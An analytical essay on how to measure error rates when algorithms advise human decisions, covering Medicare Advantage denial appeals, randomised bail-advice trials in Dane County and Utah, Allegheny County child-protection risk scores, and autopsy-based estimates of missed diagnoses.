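### Bounds on the reversal rate

Appeal outcomes are much better documented than the allegations. In June 2024 figures from the HHS inspector general (OIG), patients and providers appealed 18 percent of nursing-facility denials and won 95 percent of those appeals, or 97 percent when naviHealth had issued the denial. The 19 insurers in those figures cover 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members. Their overall denial rate was 12 percent, and individual insurers' rates ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7 percent of the denials its members appealed, according to a July letter from the Senate Permanent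 Subcommittee on Investigations (2026).

How many denials would the insurers have overturned if everyone had appealed? Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* the share of those appeals that succeed. Appeals that have already succeeded account for *ar* of all denials. The other 1 − *a* went unappealed, and an unknown share *u* of them would have been overturned too. The total is

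*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

Since *u* can be anything from 0 to 1, the total must lie between *ar* and *ar* + (1 − *a*). For nursing-facility requests, the lower bound *ar* is 0.18 × 0.95, or 17 percent. Adding the 82 percent of denials that nobody appealed gives an upper bound of 99 percent.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the same two rates for all types of requests. The table shows the bounds for both, and those implied by the Lokken plaintiffs' allegation.

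| | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Lokken plaintiffs' allegation | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | 99.98% |

The distance between the bounds is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on the appeal rate. A higher reversal rate raises both bounds by the same amount. If the plaintiffs' figures are right, almost any share of the denials could have been wrong, including 90 percent.

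If patients mostly appeal when they have a strong case, the denials they don't appeal are no more likely to be overturned on review than the ones they do. Under that assumption, *u* can't exceed *r*, and the upper bounds drop to 95 percent for nursing facilities and 81 percent for all requests.

That assumption is plausible for a minor scan but less so for very sick people. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, points out that patients with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. Insurers denied 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent for everyone else. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from the care-provider association LeadingAge, reports that some insurers defended these denials by saying that residents with severe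 cognitive impairment could not take part meaningfully in daily therapy. Many of those residents would also struggle to file an appeal.

### A random sample of denials

Someone has to read the unappealed cases to find out about them. The inspector general had already done this once. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of the prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. The sample covered services of every kind and included 247 eligible cases.

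Experts in Medicare's rules read each file and sent the cases that depended on medical need to a physician. If that physician thought the care unnecessary, the denial generally counted as correct. If the physician thought it necessary, a panel of three had to agree, and a rules expert then checked that the request met Medicare's other conditions. This procedure made it harder to find an error than to uphold a denial, so the reported error rate may be somewhat low. The reviewers had only the records that insurers supplied.

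The inspector general's office estimated that 13.3 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent), or about 1,600 requests in one week. Insurers had reversed only about a fifth of these denials within three months. The rest, about 10.5 percent of all denials, were still in force when the office asked for the files.

The 13 percent is a share of all denials, while the 95 percent in the 2026 report is a share of the few that patients appealed. The two reports also cover different care in different years. The 2019 sample included scans, walkers and injections, and it predates a rule that took effect in 2024 and bars insurers from applying stricter criteria than traditional Medicare does. The inspector general's reviewers applied Medicare's rules to the file, whereas an insurer's appeal staff may be more generous or may see new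 evidence. Given these differences, the 13 percent does not contradict the lower bound of 17 percent for nursing facilities.

Appeals from 2019, the same year as the random sample, allow a fairer comparison. According to KFF, patients appealed 7.5 percent of Medicare Advantage denials that year, and more than eight in ten of those appeals succeeded. If patients had appealed every denial, insurers would therefore have overturned somewhere between about 6 and 99 percent of them. The random sample, although small, gave an interval only about ten percentage points wide.

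The sample also shows that the appealed cases were unusual. Insurers had reversed every appealed denial in it where the request met the coverage rules, so the 10.5 percent of denials that were still in force despite meeting those rules must have gone unappealed. If 92.5 percent of all denials went unappealed that year, roughly 11 percent of those were for requests that met the rules. An analyst who applied the reversal rate of more than 80 percent to the unappealed denials would have overestimated their error rate about sevenfold.

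A deployer could narrow its own bounds in the same way. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 180, and the insurer reverses 171. Its appeal staff then review a random sample of 200 of the 820 unappealed denials and find 60 they would reverse. That puts *u*, the reversal rate for unappealed denials, at 30 percent, give or take about 6 points. Between 37 and 47 percent of all denials should then be reversed, compared with a range of 17 to 99 percent from the appeals alone. A sample of 50 with the same reversal rate would give a range of 31 to 52 percent.

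The reviewers should also judge some appealed cases, without knowing which cases were appealed, so that the same standard applies to all of them. The choice of reviewers matters as much as the random draw, as the lenient attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals showed.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) reviews samples of denials in its yearly audits of insurers, but the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) noted in 2022 that CMS did not calculate an error rate from them. OIG now plans a detailed review of a sample of case files on care after hospital stays, according to LeadingAge.

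### The insurers' reply

*OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general had not separated denials over paperwork from denials on medical grounds. AHIP also said that providers often win on appeal by sending information missing from the original request. In such a case, the insurer could have been right both to deny the original request and to approve it on appeal.

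The files from 2019 show that a denial can be wrong even if the insurer reverses it only after receiving new documents. One insurer refused a CT scan for a woman with endometrial cancer and approved it five weeks later, after her provider appealed and sent more information. The inspector general's physicians found that the original request had already contained enough to justify the scan, although the reversal looked like the kind AHIP describes. Another insurer denied a request for Botox to treat incontinence because it wanted records of the patient's earlier treatment, which were already in the file.

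These cases do not show how often this happens, and the overall numbers partly support the insurers. Appeals overturned at least 6 percent of all denials in 2019. In the random sample, only 2.8 percent of denials (interval 1.4 to 5.7) both involved a request that met the rules and were later reversed. By that comparison, perhaps half of the reversals involved requests that the inspector general's reviewers would also have refused. Late paperwork or generous appeal staff could explain many of them. The comparison is rough because the 6 percent includes partial reversals and covers all insurers for the whole year.

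Yaver proposes that insurers give a reason for every reversal, which would distinguish a wrong decision from a billing mistake or a change in the patient's health. Because an insurer's explanation may be self-serving, a stricter test would have an independent reviewer read the original file and record a decision before opening the documents that arrived with the appeal. If the original file was sufficient, the denial was an error. Otherwise, the insurer followed the rules, but the patient still waited about six days, and calling the hospital for the missing page might have served the patient better.

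### Who hears the appeal

Most appeals fail in another part of American insurance, the plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that members appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims for in-network care, and that insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials they reconsidered.

Marketplace insurers reverse a much smaller share of appealed denials than Medicare Advantage insurers do, but that doesn't necessarily mean they make fewer mistakes. The marketplace figures concern bills for care already given, and only 5 percent of the recorded reasons for denial were about medical necessity. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, an outside contractor reviews the case, whereas marketplace patients took only about 4 percent of upheld denials to an outside reviewer.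 An insurer that expects outside review has more reason to reverse a denial itself, although nobody has tested how much of the gap in reversal rates this explains.

Reversal rates vary widely even within Medicare Advantage. The companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers the same 19 insurers in the same month. The insurers reversed 43 percent of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation, which is more intensive than nursing-facility care, and 36 percent for long-term hospital care. For inpatient rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14 percent at one insurer to 86 percent at another.

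Two insurers can make equally good first decisions and still have very different reversal rates. Suppose each receives 100 appeals, of which 50 concern wrongful denials. Strict appeal staff at one insurer reverse 20 denials, and lenient staff at the other reverse 80. The second insurer looks four times worse, but it may have corrected all 50 errors, while the first left at least 30 in place. If an insurer set its appeal staff a target for fewer reversals, they could meet it by rejecting more appeals.

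### Whether the algorithm caused the errors

Insurers seem to have reversed nearly all appealed denials, whether or not naviHealth was involved, so the 97 percent reversal rate for the company's denials does not support LeadingAge's claim that naviHealth's algorithm keeps getting decisions wrong. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them, so it issued about 58 percent of all denials. If patients appealed its denials as often as others, insurers must have reversed about 92 percent of the appealed denials that naviHealth had no part in, which an algorithm used only by naviHealth can't explain.

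nH Predict may not have been in use for these decisions. The 2026 data cover admissions in June 2024, and UnitedHealth Group says coordinators had stopped using the tool for prior authorisation 13 months earlier. The Lokken plaintiffs dispute the company's account of how it used the tool, and the court has not yet ruled on that. But Lokken's own complaint was about the end of a stay, and the admissions data contain no decisions about ending a stay.

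naviHealth did deny more requests than insurers' own staff (11 percent) or other contractors (9 percent). It may have received harder cases, or its clients may have given it stricter instructions. For-profit insurers denied 13 percent of requests and non-profits 8 percent, so the contractor's rate depends partly on which insurers hire it. An analyst would at least have to compare similar patients of the same insurer before blaming naviHealth, and even then its staff, training and targets would be mixed up with its software.

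Comparing denials before and after the tool arrived has the same problem. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. But the tool arrived together with the contractor and its staff, and the pandemic disrupted the figures because insurers could suspend prior authorisation in 2020. Later figures suggest that the tool mattered less for admissions. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6 percent of requests in 2022 and 12.9 percent in June 2024, although it says the coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission reviews between those dates. The forecasts may never have made much difference, or the staff may have learned to make similar judgements without them.

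To isolate the tool's effect, naviHealth would have to randomly choose which patients' forecasts coordinators see and keep everything else the same. In continued-stay reviews, it could then compare when coordinators scheduled the checks and how soon payment stopped. A difference between the groups would show that the forecast changed decisions, but not that it harmed patients, because shorter stays might be just as good for them. Physicians who did not know each patient's group would therefore need to judge a random sample of decisions from both groups, including those that nobody appealed. If they found that payment ended wrongly more often when coordinators had seen the forecast, and chance could not explain the difference, the tool would be the cause.

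## Bail hearings in Dane County: withholding the AI's advice at random

A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, has run the kind of experiment that naviHealth would need. The judge saw a computer-generated risk assessment in about half of the bail hearings, chosen at random, and decided the rest without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases, all first arrests. They could estimate how much the advice changed the number of wrong decisions, although nobody knows how many there were in either half.

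### The assessment and the trial

After an arrest in Dane County, a judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail, which the person must pay to go free. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to give the judge a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a missed court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either a signature bond or cash bail.

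Dozens of American jurisdictions use the PSA, according to *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the results rounded to make scoring easy. It also cites a review of the PSA and five other pretrial tools that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

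The judge made the final decision in every case, so a court can run such a trial even where the law requires a human decision. Arrested people did not know whether the judge had seen their scores, which matters because the method assumes that the advice affects their behaviour only through the judge's decision. Telling someone that the system predicted they would reoffend could violate that assumption.

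### Selective labels

Let *D* be 1 if the judge sets cash bail and 0 if the judge releases the person on a signature bond. Let *Y*(0) be 1 if police would arrest the person for a new crime after release on a signature bond, and 0 otherwise. *Y*(0) is defined for everyone, including people given cash bail. A false negative is a release followed by an arrest for a new crime (*D* = 0, *Y*(0) = 1). A false positive is cash bail for someone police would not have arrested for a new crime after release on a signature bond (*D* = 1, *Y*(0) = 0).

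The court observes *Y*(0) only when *D* = 0, so it can count its false negatives but can't tell which of the people given cash bail were false positives. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) describe the same gap in lending and hiring, where a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid and an employer never learns how a rejected candidate would have performed. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can be too high, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

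Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain why an analyst can't fill the gap by assuming that people given cash bail would have behaved like released people of the same age and criminal record. A judge may have noticed something missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. If judges use such details well, the people they hold are riskier than released people with identical records, and the analyst will count too many false positives.

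### Deriving the change in errors

The figures in this table are invented. "Behaved" means that police did not arrest the person for a new crime.

| Per 1,000 hearings | Released, behaved | Released, rearrested | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 600 | 150 | 250 |
| With advice | 560 | 140 | 300 |

False negatives fall from 150 to 140, or by 1 percentage point. To find the change in false positives, let *B* be the number of people per 1,000 who would behave if released. Because a random draw decided which hearings had the advice, *B* is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of these people either goes free, and the court can count them, or gets cash bail and becomes a false positive. So

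*B* = 600 + (false positives without advice)

*B* = 560 + (false positives with advice)

Subtracting one line from the other removes *B*. False positives must have risen by 40, or 4 percentage points, which equals the fall in the number of people who were free and behaved.

The total number of errors remains unknown because *B* could be anything from 600 to 850. The judge could have made between 150 and 400 errors without advice and between 180 and 430 with it. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the advice adds 30 errors whatever the value of *B*.

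The rearrest rate among released people is 20 percent in both groups (150 of 750 and 140 of 700), so a court that tracked only that rate would wrongly conclude that the advice made no difference.

Whether the advice did harm also depends on how bad each error is. If *w* is the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative, the advice changes the total cost per 1,000 hearings by

−10 + 40*w*

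At equal weights (*w* = 1), the advice is harmful because it adds 30 errors. It breaks even at *w* = 0.25. Someone who thinks that ten releases followed by a new crime are worse than 40 unnecessary cash bails would want the judge to have the advice. Whether the advice helps depends on how the two kinds of error are weighed, which the data can't determine. Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend reporting the range of weights for which each option is better.

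The same calculation works for a bank that shows loan officers an AI's advice on a random half of applications. If officers make 20 fewer good loans per 1,000 applications when they see the advice, they must be rejecting, on net, 20 more people who would have repaid.

### What the trial found

The case counts appear in an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
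|---|---|---|
| Judge released, PSA recommended release | 510 | 543 |
| Judge released, PSA recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended release | 89 | 70 |
| Judge set cash bail, PSA recommended cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All | 943 | 948 |

Judges' decisions matched the AI's recommendation in 70 percent of cases when they had not seen it and 75.5 percent when they had, a rise of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. The advice therefore seems to have changed some decisions. A deployer that measured success by how often staff follow the tool would have counted this as an improvement.

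But the changes did not make decisions measurably better or worse. With new crime as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false positives, false negatives or total errors, overall or for men, women, white or non-white people.

The share of people given cash bail hardly changed either, at 25.2 percent without the PSA and 25.6 percent with it. The change in false positives minus the change in false negatives always equals the change in the cash bail rate. In the invented example, this is 4 − (−1) = 5 points. In Dane County the rate rose by only 0.4 points, so the advice could have reduced errors substantially only by helping the judge choose different people for cash bail, lowering both kinds of error together.

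Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for types of case in which the advice might help. The best rule they found would show the judge the PSA only when the scores for missed court dates and new crime were relatively high and the violence flag was on. This rule would reduce the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

### Bounds for the tool alone

No group in the trial had its cases decided by the PSA alone. But the PSA's recommendation is known for every case, so the analysts could put bounds on how much better or worse the court would do if it always followed that recommendation.

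In the 943 hearings without advice, the judge and the PSA would have made the same errors wherever they agreed. In 195 cases the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the court knows how those people behaved. If three-quarters of them, or 146, stayed out of trouble, in line with the overall rearrest rate of 25 percent, following the PSA would have turned those 146 into false positives. In another 89 cases the judge set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, following the PSA would have removed only 89 false positives, for a net increase of at least 57 over the judge's decisions.

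The total number of errors is less certain. The PSA would have avoided 49 false negatives among the 195 cases, and in each of the other 89 it would have either corrected an error or made a new one. On these assumptions, the PSA would have made between 8 and 186 more errors than the judge.

The published analysis combines both halves of the trial to narrow the bounds and allows for sampling error. It found that the PSA alone would produce substantially more false positives than the judge, while the difference in false negatives was generally too uncertain to call. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. There was no weight between 0.01 and 100 at which the PSA was clearly better. (A language model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers had it decide the same cases.)

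The strictness of the recommendations partly explains this result. In the hearings where the PSA's advice was withheld from the judge, the PSA recommended cash bail 36 percent of the time, and the judge set it 25 percent of the time. The tool might rank people by risk quite well and still produce many false positives because the county's formula recommended cash bail too readily.

### How many cases a trial needs

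A finding of no significant change is only informative if the trial was large enough to detect a change that matters. The usual rule for two groups of equal size is

cases per group = 16 × variance ÷ (change)²

which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the 5 percent significance level. For an error that occurs in a share *p* of cases, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Detecting a change of 2 percentage points from a base of 20 percent therefore takes 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.02², or 6,400 cases in each group. An office that decides 100 cases a week would need about two and a half years.

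That figure applies to an error that the deployer can see in every case, such as a release followed by a new arrest. Measuring the change in total errors takes a larger trial because the deployer has to infer the false positives. To estimate that change with both kinds of error weighted equally, an analyst can score each case +1 if the person was free and rearrested, −1 if the person was free and not rearrested, and 0 for cash bail, then compare the groups' average scores. In the invented example, this score has a variance of about 0.54 instead of 0.16, so the rule gives about 21,500 cases per group.

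The Dane County trial is reasonably powered, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say, but only for large effects. With about 945 cases per group, the rule implies that the trial could reliably detect a change of about 5 points in false negatives from a base of 20 percent, or nearly 10 points in total errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the details of each case, which makes somewhat smaller changes detectable. The results make a large benefit or harm unlikely, but the PSA could still have changed the error rate by 2 or 3 points in either direction.

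### Other limits of the trial

The 1,891 cases are interim data, about 40 percent of the cases enrolled in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method. The data come from one county with few judges, and the analysis does not adjust for which judge heard the case. Another court's judges might use the same scores better or worse.

Spillover could also hide an effect. The calculation assumes that advice in one case does not influence decisions in others, but a judge who sees the PSA in half of all hearings may learn which defendants it rates as risky and apply that knowledge in the other half. The tool would then influence decisions in both groups, and the measured difference would be too small. Using only first arrests prevents a person's earlier hearing from affecting a later one, but it does not stop the judge from learning. A court could instead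 assign each judge to work either with or without the tool, but it would need many judges to average out other differences between them.

The choice of outcome also matters. The main results use arrests for new crimes, which miss unreported crimes and depend on how closely police watch a neighbourhood. The 2024 version also looked at missed court dates and violent crime. For both, it found that the PSA alone would make significantly more errors in total than the judge. Violent crime is rarer than crime in general, so more of the people given cash bail count as false positives if violent crime is the outcome the court cares about.

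"Released" is also only approximate. Some people pay cash bail and go home, while others get a signature bond but stay in jail because, for instance, immigration authorities want them held. Someone in jail has little chance to commit a new crime, so the data may show no new crime for a person who would have committed one at home.

### A larger trial in Utah

Imai and colleagues report a second trial, in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first-arrest cases. The researchers randomised by defendant, so that anyone arrested again would stay in the same group. Judges there make the first bail decision from a file, without a hearing. This table gives the published percentages as cases per 1,000, counting new arrests within two years.

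| Per 1,000 cases | Released, behaved | Released, rearrested | Cash bail or stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the PSA | 161 | 22 | 817 |
| With the PSA | 206 | 30 | 764 |

Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, and seeing those recommendations made them more lenient. By the same subtraction as before, false positives fell by about 4.5 percentage points and false negatives rose by about 0.8. The margins of error are roughly 1.5 and 0.6 points, so neither change is likely to be due to chance. The advice reduced the total harm from errors if an unnecessary cash bail is more than about a fifth as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Imai and colleagues likewise find that the case for showing judges the PSA generally gets stronger as cash bail is treated as more harmful.

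The same tool thus appears to have had little effect in Wisconsin and a clear one in Utah. This may be because Utah's judges started out releasing so few people that even a cautious tool often recommended more leniency. A deployer can't safely assume that a trial elsewhere predicts the effect in its own office.

Imai and colleagues also question what counts as an error. The Dane County method treats cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended after release. But some people would offend after either decision, so cash bail prevents nothing, and others might offend only because of it. To give these cases different weights, the researchers had to assume that their data included everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. That assumption is more plausible for their Utah data than for data from most courts, because the researchers obtained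 the files that the judges had read, including the police officer's account of each arrest.

A deployer can make a cruder check without that assumption by comparing the rates of new arrests among everyone in each group, whatever the judge decided. In Utah, the rate calculated from the published figures is about 16 percent without the PSA and 17 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The extra releases may therefore have led to few or no additional crimes.

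### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some organisations can't withhold the AI's advice, because a law requires staff to see it or the software displays it to everyone. If they assign cases to staff at random, differences between staff members can provide some of the information that withholding the advice would have.

Suppose a court assigns cases at random to two judges. Out of every 1,000 people, the strict judge releases 600, and police rearrest 90 of them. The lenient judge releases 900, and police rearrest 180. The strict judge's records alone show only that between 90 and 490 people would offend if released, since the 400 who stayed in jail could all have behaved or all have offended. The lenient judge's records narrow the range to between 180 and 280. Because both judges see the same mix of people, that range applies to the strict judge's cases too. At most 280 people would offend,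 and the strict judge released 90 of them, so at most 190 of the 400 people held would have offended and at least 210 would have behaved.

If the lenient judge also releases everyone the strict judge would, the 300 extra releases led to 90 extra arrests, so 30 percent of the people on whom they differ would offend if released. The offense rate among the 100 people whom even the lenient judge holds remains unknown.

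This works only if the judges differ in leniency, the court assigns cases at random, and a released person's behaviour does not depend on which judge made the decision. The last condition fails if strict judges attach drug tests or monitoring to their releases more often. Even when all three conditions hold, the data usually give only bounds. To get an exact answer, Chen and colleagues must also assume that, among people with the same recorded details, those whose release depends most on the choice of judge are neither riskier nor safer than the rest. They consider this assumption too strong to rely on, and derive bounds for when it fails.

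Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that used this approach to compare judges with a machine learning model. In simulations, the model's choices could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the next riskiest, so a judge's strictness is a poor guide to accuracy.

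In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse when overriding an algorithm than the algorithm would have done, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. In Dane County, the judge made fewer unnecessary cash bail decisions than the PSA recommended, but the PSA's recommendations were much stricter than the judge's decisions. A fair test of someone's ability to judge risk has to hold the release rate fixed, so the Dane County result does not necessarily contradict theirs. The two studies also involved different algorithms and courts.

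Judges who did better than the algorithm seem to have used helpful information that it lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, while the other judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. This explanation is tentative because the sample of 62 judges is small.

Comparisons of this kind can estimate the accuracy of the judges or the tool, which the withheld-advice test can only put bounds on. They don't show how the advice changed the judges' decisions, because that requires decisions made without it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation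 changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the tool's advice may expect less blame if the person offends. If so, advice can influence decisions even when it gives the judge no new information about the risk.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

It would be unethical to give child-protection workers false risk scores to see whether they notice, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave workers such scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the records to study how workers respond to bad advice.

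Staff on the county's hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will enter foster care or be reported again. If the foster-care score is 18 or higher, the system labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

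For a time, the live system wrongly set some of the tool's inputs to zero. The researchers later recalculated the scores from corrected data, so they had both the score the worker saw and the one the worker should have seen. The two scores were usually equal or close, but some differed by many points. The study covers 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

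The workers took the tool into account, choosing different reports to investigate after it arrived. The share they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has staff for. Among reports that should have had the mandatory label according to the corrected scores, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Workers also didn't follow the displayed score blindly. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the reports whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, and investigated clearly fewer of the overestimated cases only in the top range of scores. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They might have investigated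 fewer of these families without the label, but there is no way to tell from the data how many fewer.

Reports that should have carried the mandatory label offer a more direct test of influence, because their correct scores were all high while the displayed scores varied. Workers investigated about the same share of these reports whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that the low scores did not mislead workers. The comparison is limited because the fault did not affect scores at random. It replaced real entries with zeros, so it may have lowered scores most for families with long records, whose calls may have been more alarming for other reasons. Low scores could then have discouraged some investigations without a visible drop in the share investigated.

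The corrected score is not ground truth either. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that a child can be at risk without needing foster care, for example when the family could manage with help at home. A worker may therefore be right to depart from even a correct score.

Later events give some support to the workers' choices. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and for 15 percent of the others. But case opening is another selective label, because no social worker visited the families whose reports the hotline had closed.

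The workers may have caught so many low scores because they could still see the missing history in the original records. They had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired later would do as well.

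## Missed diagnoses: what autopsies and return visits reveal

A patient whose doctor has missed a disease usually doesn't know it, so nobody complains, and the record looks like that of any other visit. *Autopsy Revelation* (Shojania, 2004) describes a 45-year-old man who came to an emergency department with sudden abdominal pain. The physician thought the man had a kidney stone and sent him home with painkillers. His mother found him dead the next morning, and an autopsy revealed a perforated stomach ulcer.

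Hospitals can look for missed diagnoses by performing autopsies or by counting patients who came back sicker. Both methods work the same way whether or not an AI system advised the doctor.

### Autopsies

Researchers who compare autopsies with doctors' earlier diagnoses count a major error when the doctors missed the main underlying disease or the primary cause of death. A major error is class I if knowing the correct diagnosis might have changed the outcome. *Changes in Rate of Autopsy-Detected Diagnostic Errors Over Time*, a 2003 review by Kaveh Shojania and colleagues, covered 53 autopsy series from a 40-year period. In the median series, 23.5 percent of autopsies revealed a major error and 9 percent a class I error. More recent figures for intensive care are similar. *Reducing diagnostic errors in critical illness*, a trade-press article, cites a pooled estimate of 19 percent for major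 missed diagnoses.

Some of these cases may not deserve to be called errors, because a disease can present so unusually that even a careful doctor would miss it, and because pathologists also make mistakes.

These percentages cover only patients who were autopsied, and few deaths now lead to an autopsy. American hospitals once autopsied 40 to 50 percent of patients who died, but by 1994 the rate was below 6 percent. Partida Contreras, Darcy and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the gap*, put it below 5 percent at most institutions today. At their hospital in El Paso, Texas, it fell from 3.9 percent in 2019 to 0.57 percent in 2025. Staff there obtained 48 consents in 2025, but only four led to an autopsy, partly because many forms were incomplete or wrong.

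Autopsies can reveal many missed diagnoses even when a hospital examines nearly every death. Doctors often attribute the high error rates to selection, because they request autopsies when a death puzzles them, but selection can't be the whole explanation. *Overestimation of clinical diagnostic performance caused by low necropsy rates*, by Shojania, Burton and colleagues, compares three intensive care units. A British unit that autopsied 8 percent of its dead found important missed diagnoses in 39 percent of autopsies. The figure was 32 percent in a French unit that autopsied 53 percent, and 26 percent in a Belgian unit that autopsied 93 percent. The units may also have differed in ways other than their autopsy rates.

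The 2003 review used all its series to estimate how often autopsies at an American hospital of the time would reveal a major error. The estimate was about 24 percent of autopsies if the hospital autopsied 5 percent of deaths, and about 8 percent if it autopsied every death. The selection of deaths for autopsy therefore explains much, but far from all, of the observed error rate.

### Correcting for a low autopsy rate

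Missing autopsies make doctors look better at diagnosis than they are. Shojania and colleagues illustrate this with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. One hospital diagnosed 77 cases in living patients and found six more at autopsy. Its apparent sensitivity, the share of true cases that doctors diagnosed before death, was 77 ÷ (77 + 6), or 93 percent.

But the hospital autopsied only 14 percent of patients who died. If missed dissections were equally common among the other deaths, the total would be 6 ÷ 0.14, or about 43. That is an overestimate, because autopsied patients are more likely to have had a missed disease. The statistical model predicts major errors in 26 percent of autopsies at a hospital with this autopsy rate, and in 10 percent if the hospital autopsied everyone. Multiplying 43 by 10/26 to correct for this gives between 16 and 17 missed cases,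 which lowers sensitivity to about 82 percent.

In the model, 26 percent of autopsied deaths and 10 percent of all deaths involved a major error, so the rate among the 86 percent of deaths without an autopsy must have been about 7 percent. Errors were therefore more than three times as common in the autopsied group. This is stronger selection than other studies cited by Shojania and colleagues suggest, since doctors in those studies had little or no ability to predict which autopsies would reveal something unexpected. Selection may have been weaker than in the model, in which case the true sensitivity was even lower than 82 percent.

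The correction becomes unstable when autopsies are rare. For tuberculosis in San Francisco, it lowered estimated sensitivity from 96 to 83 percent, but the plausible range was 42 to 91 percent because nobody knew the exact autopsy rate. Shojania and colleagues conclude that rates below 10 percent are too low for a reliable assessment, which rules out most American hospitals today. Autopsies also can't detect a missed disease that the patient survived.

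### Strokes after a diagnosis of dizziness

Return visits can provide evidence of missed diagnoses in living patients. But people return to hospital for many reasons, and *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, by Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), notes that a simple count of return visits predicts errors poorly. *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*, by Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018), describes a method that counts only returns in which a particular disease follows a particular symptom.

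The analyst first needs a symptom and a disease with a plausible medical link, such as dizziness and stroke. A small stroke, or a brief blockage that clears by itself, can cause only dizziness, so a doctor may mistake it for a harmless inner-ear problem. Without treatment, the risk of a major stroke is high for the next 30 days and tapers off by about day 90.

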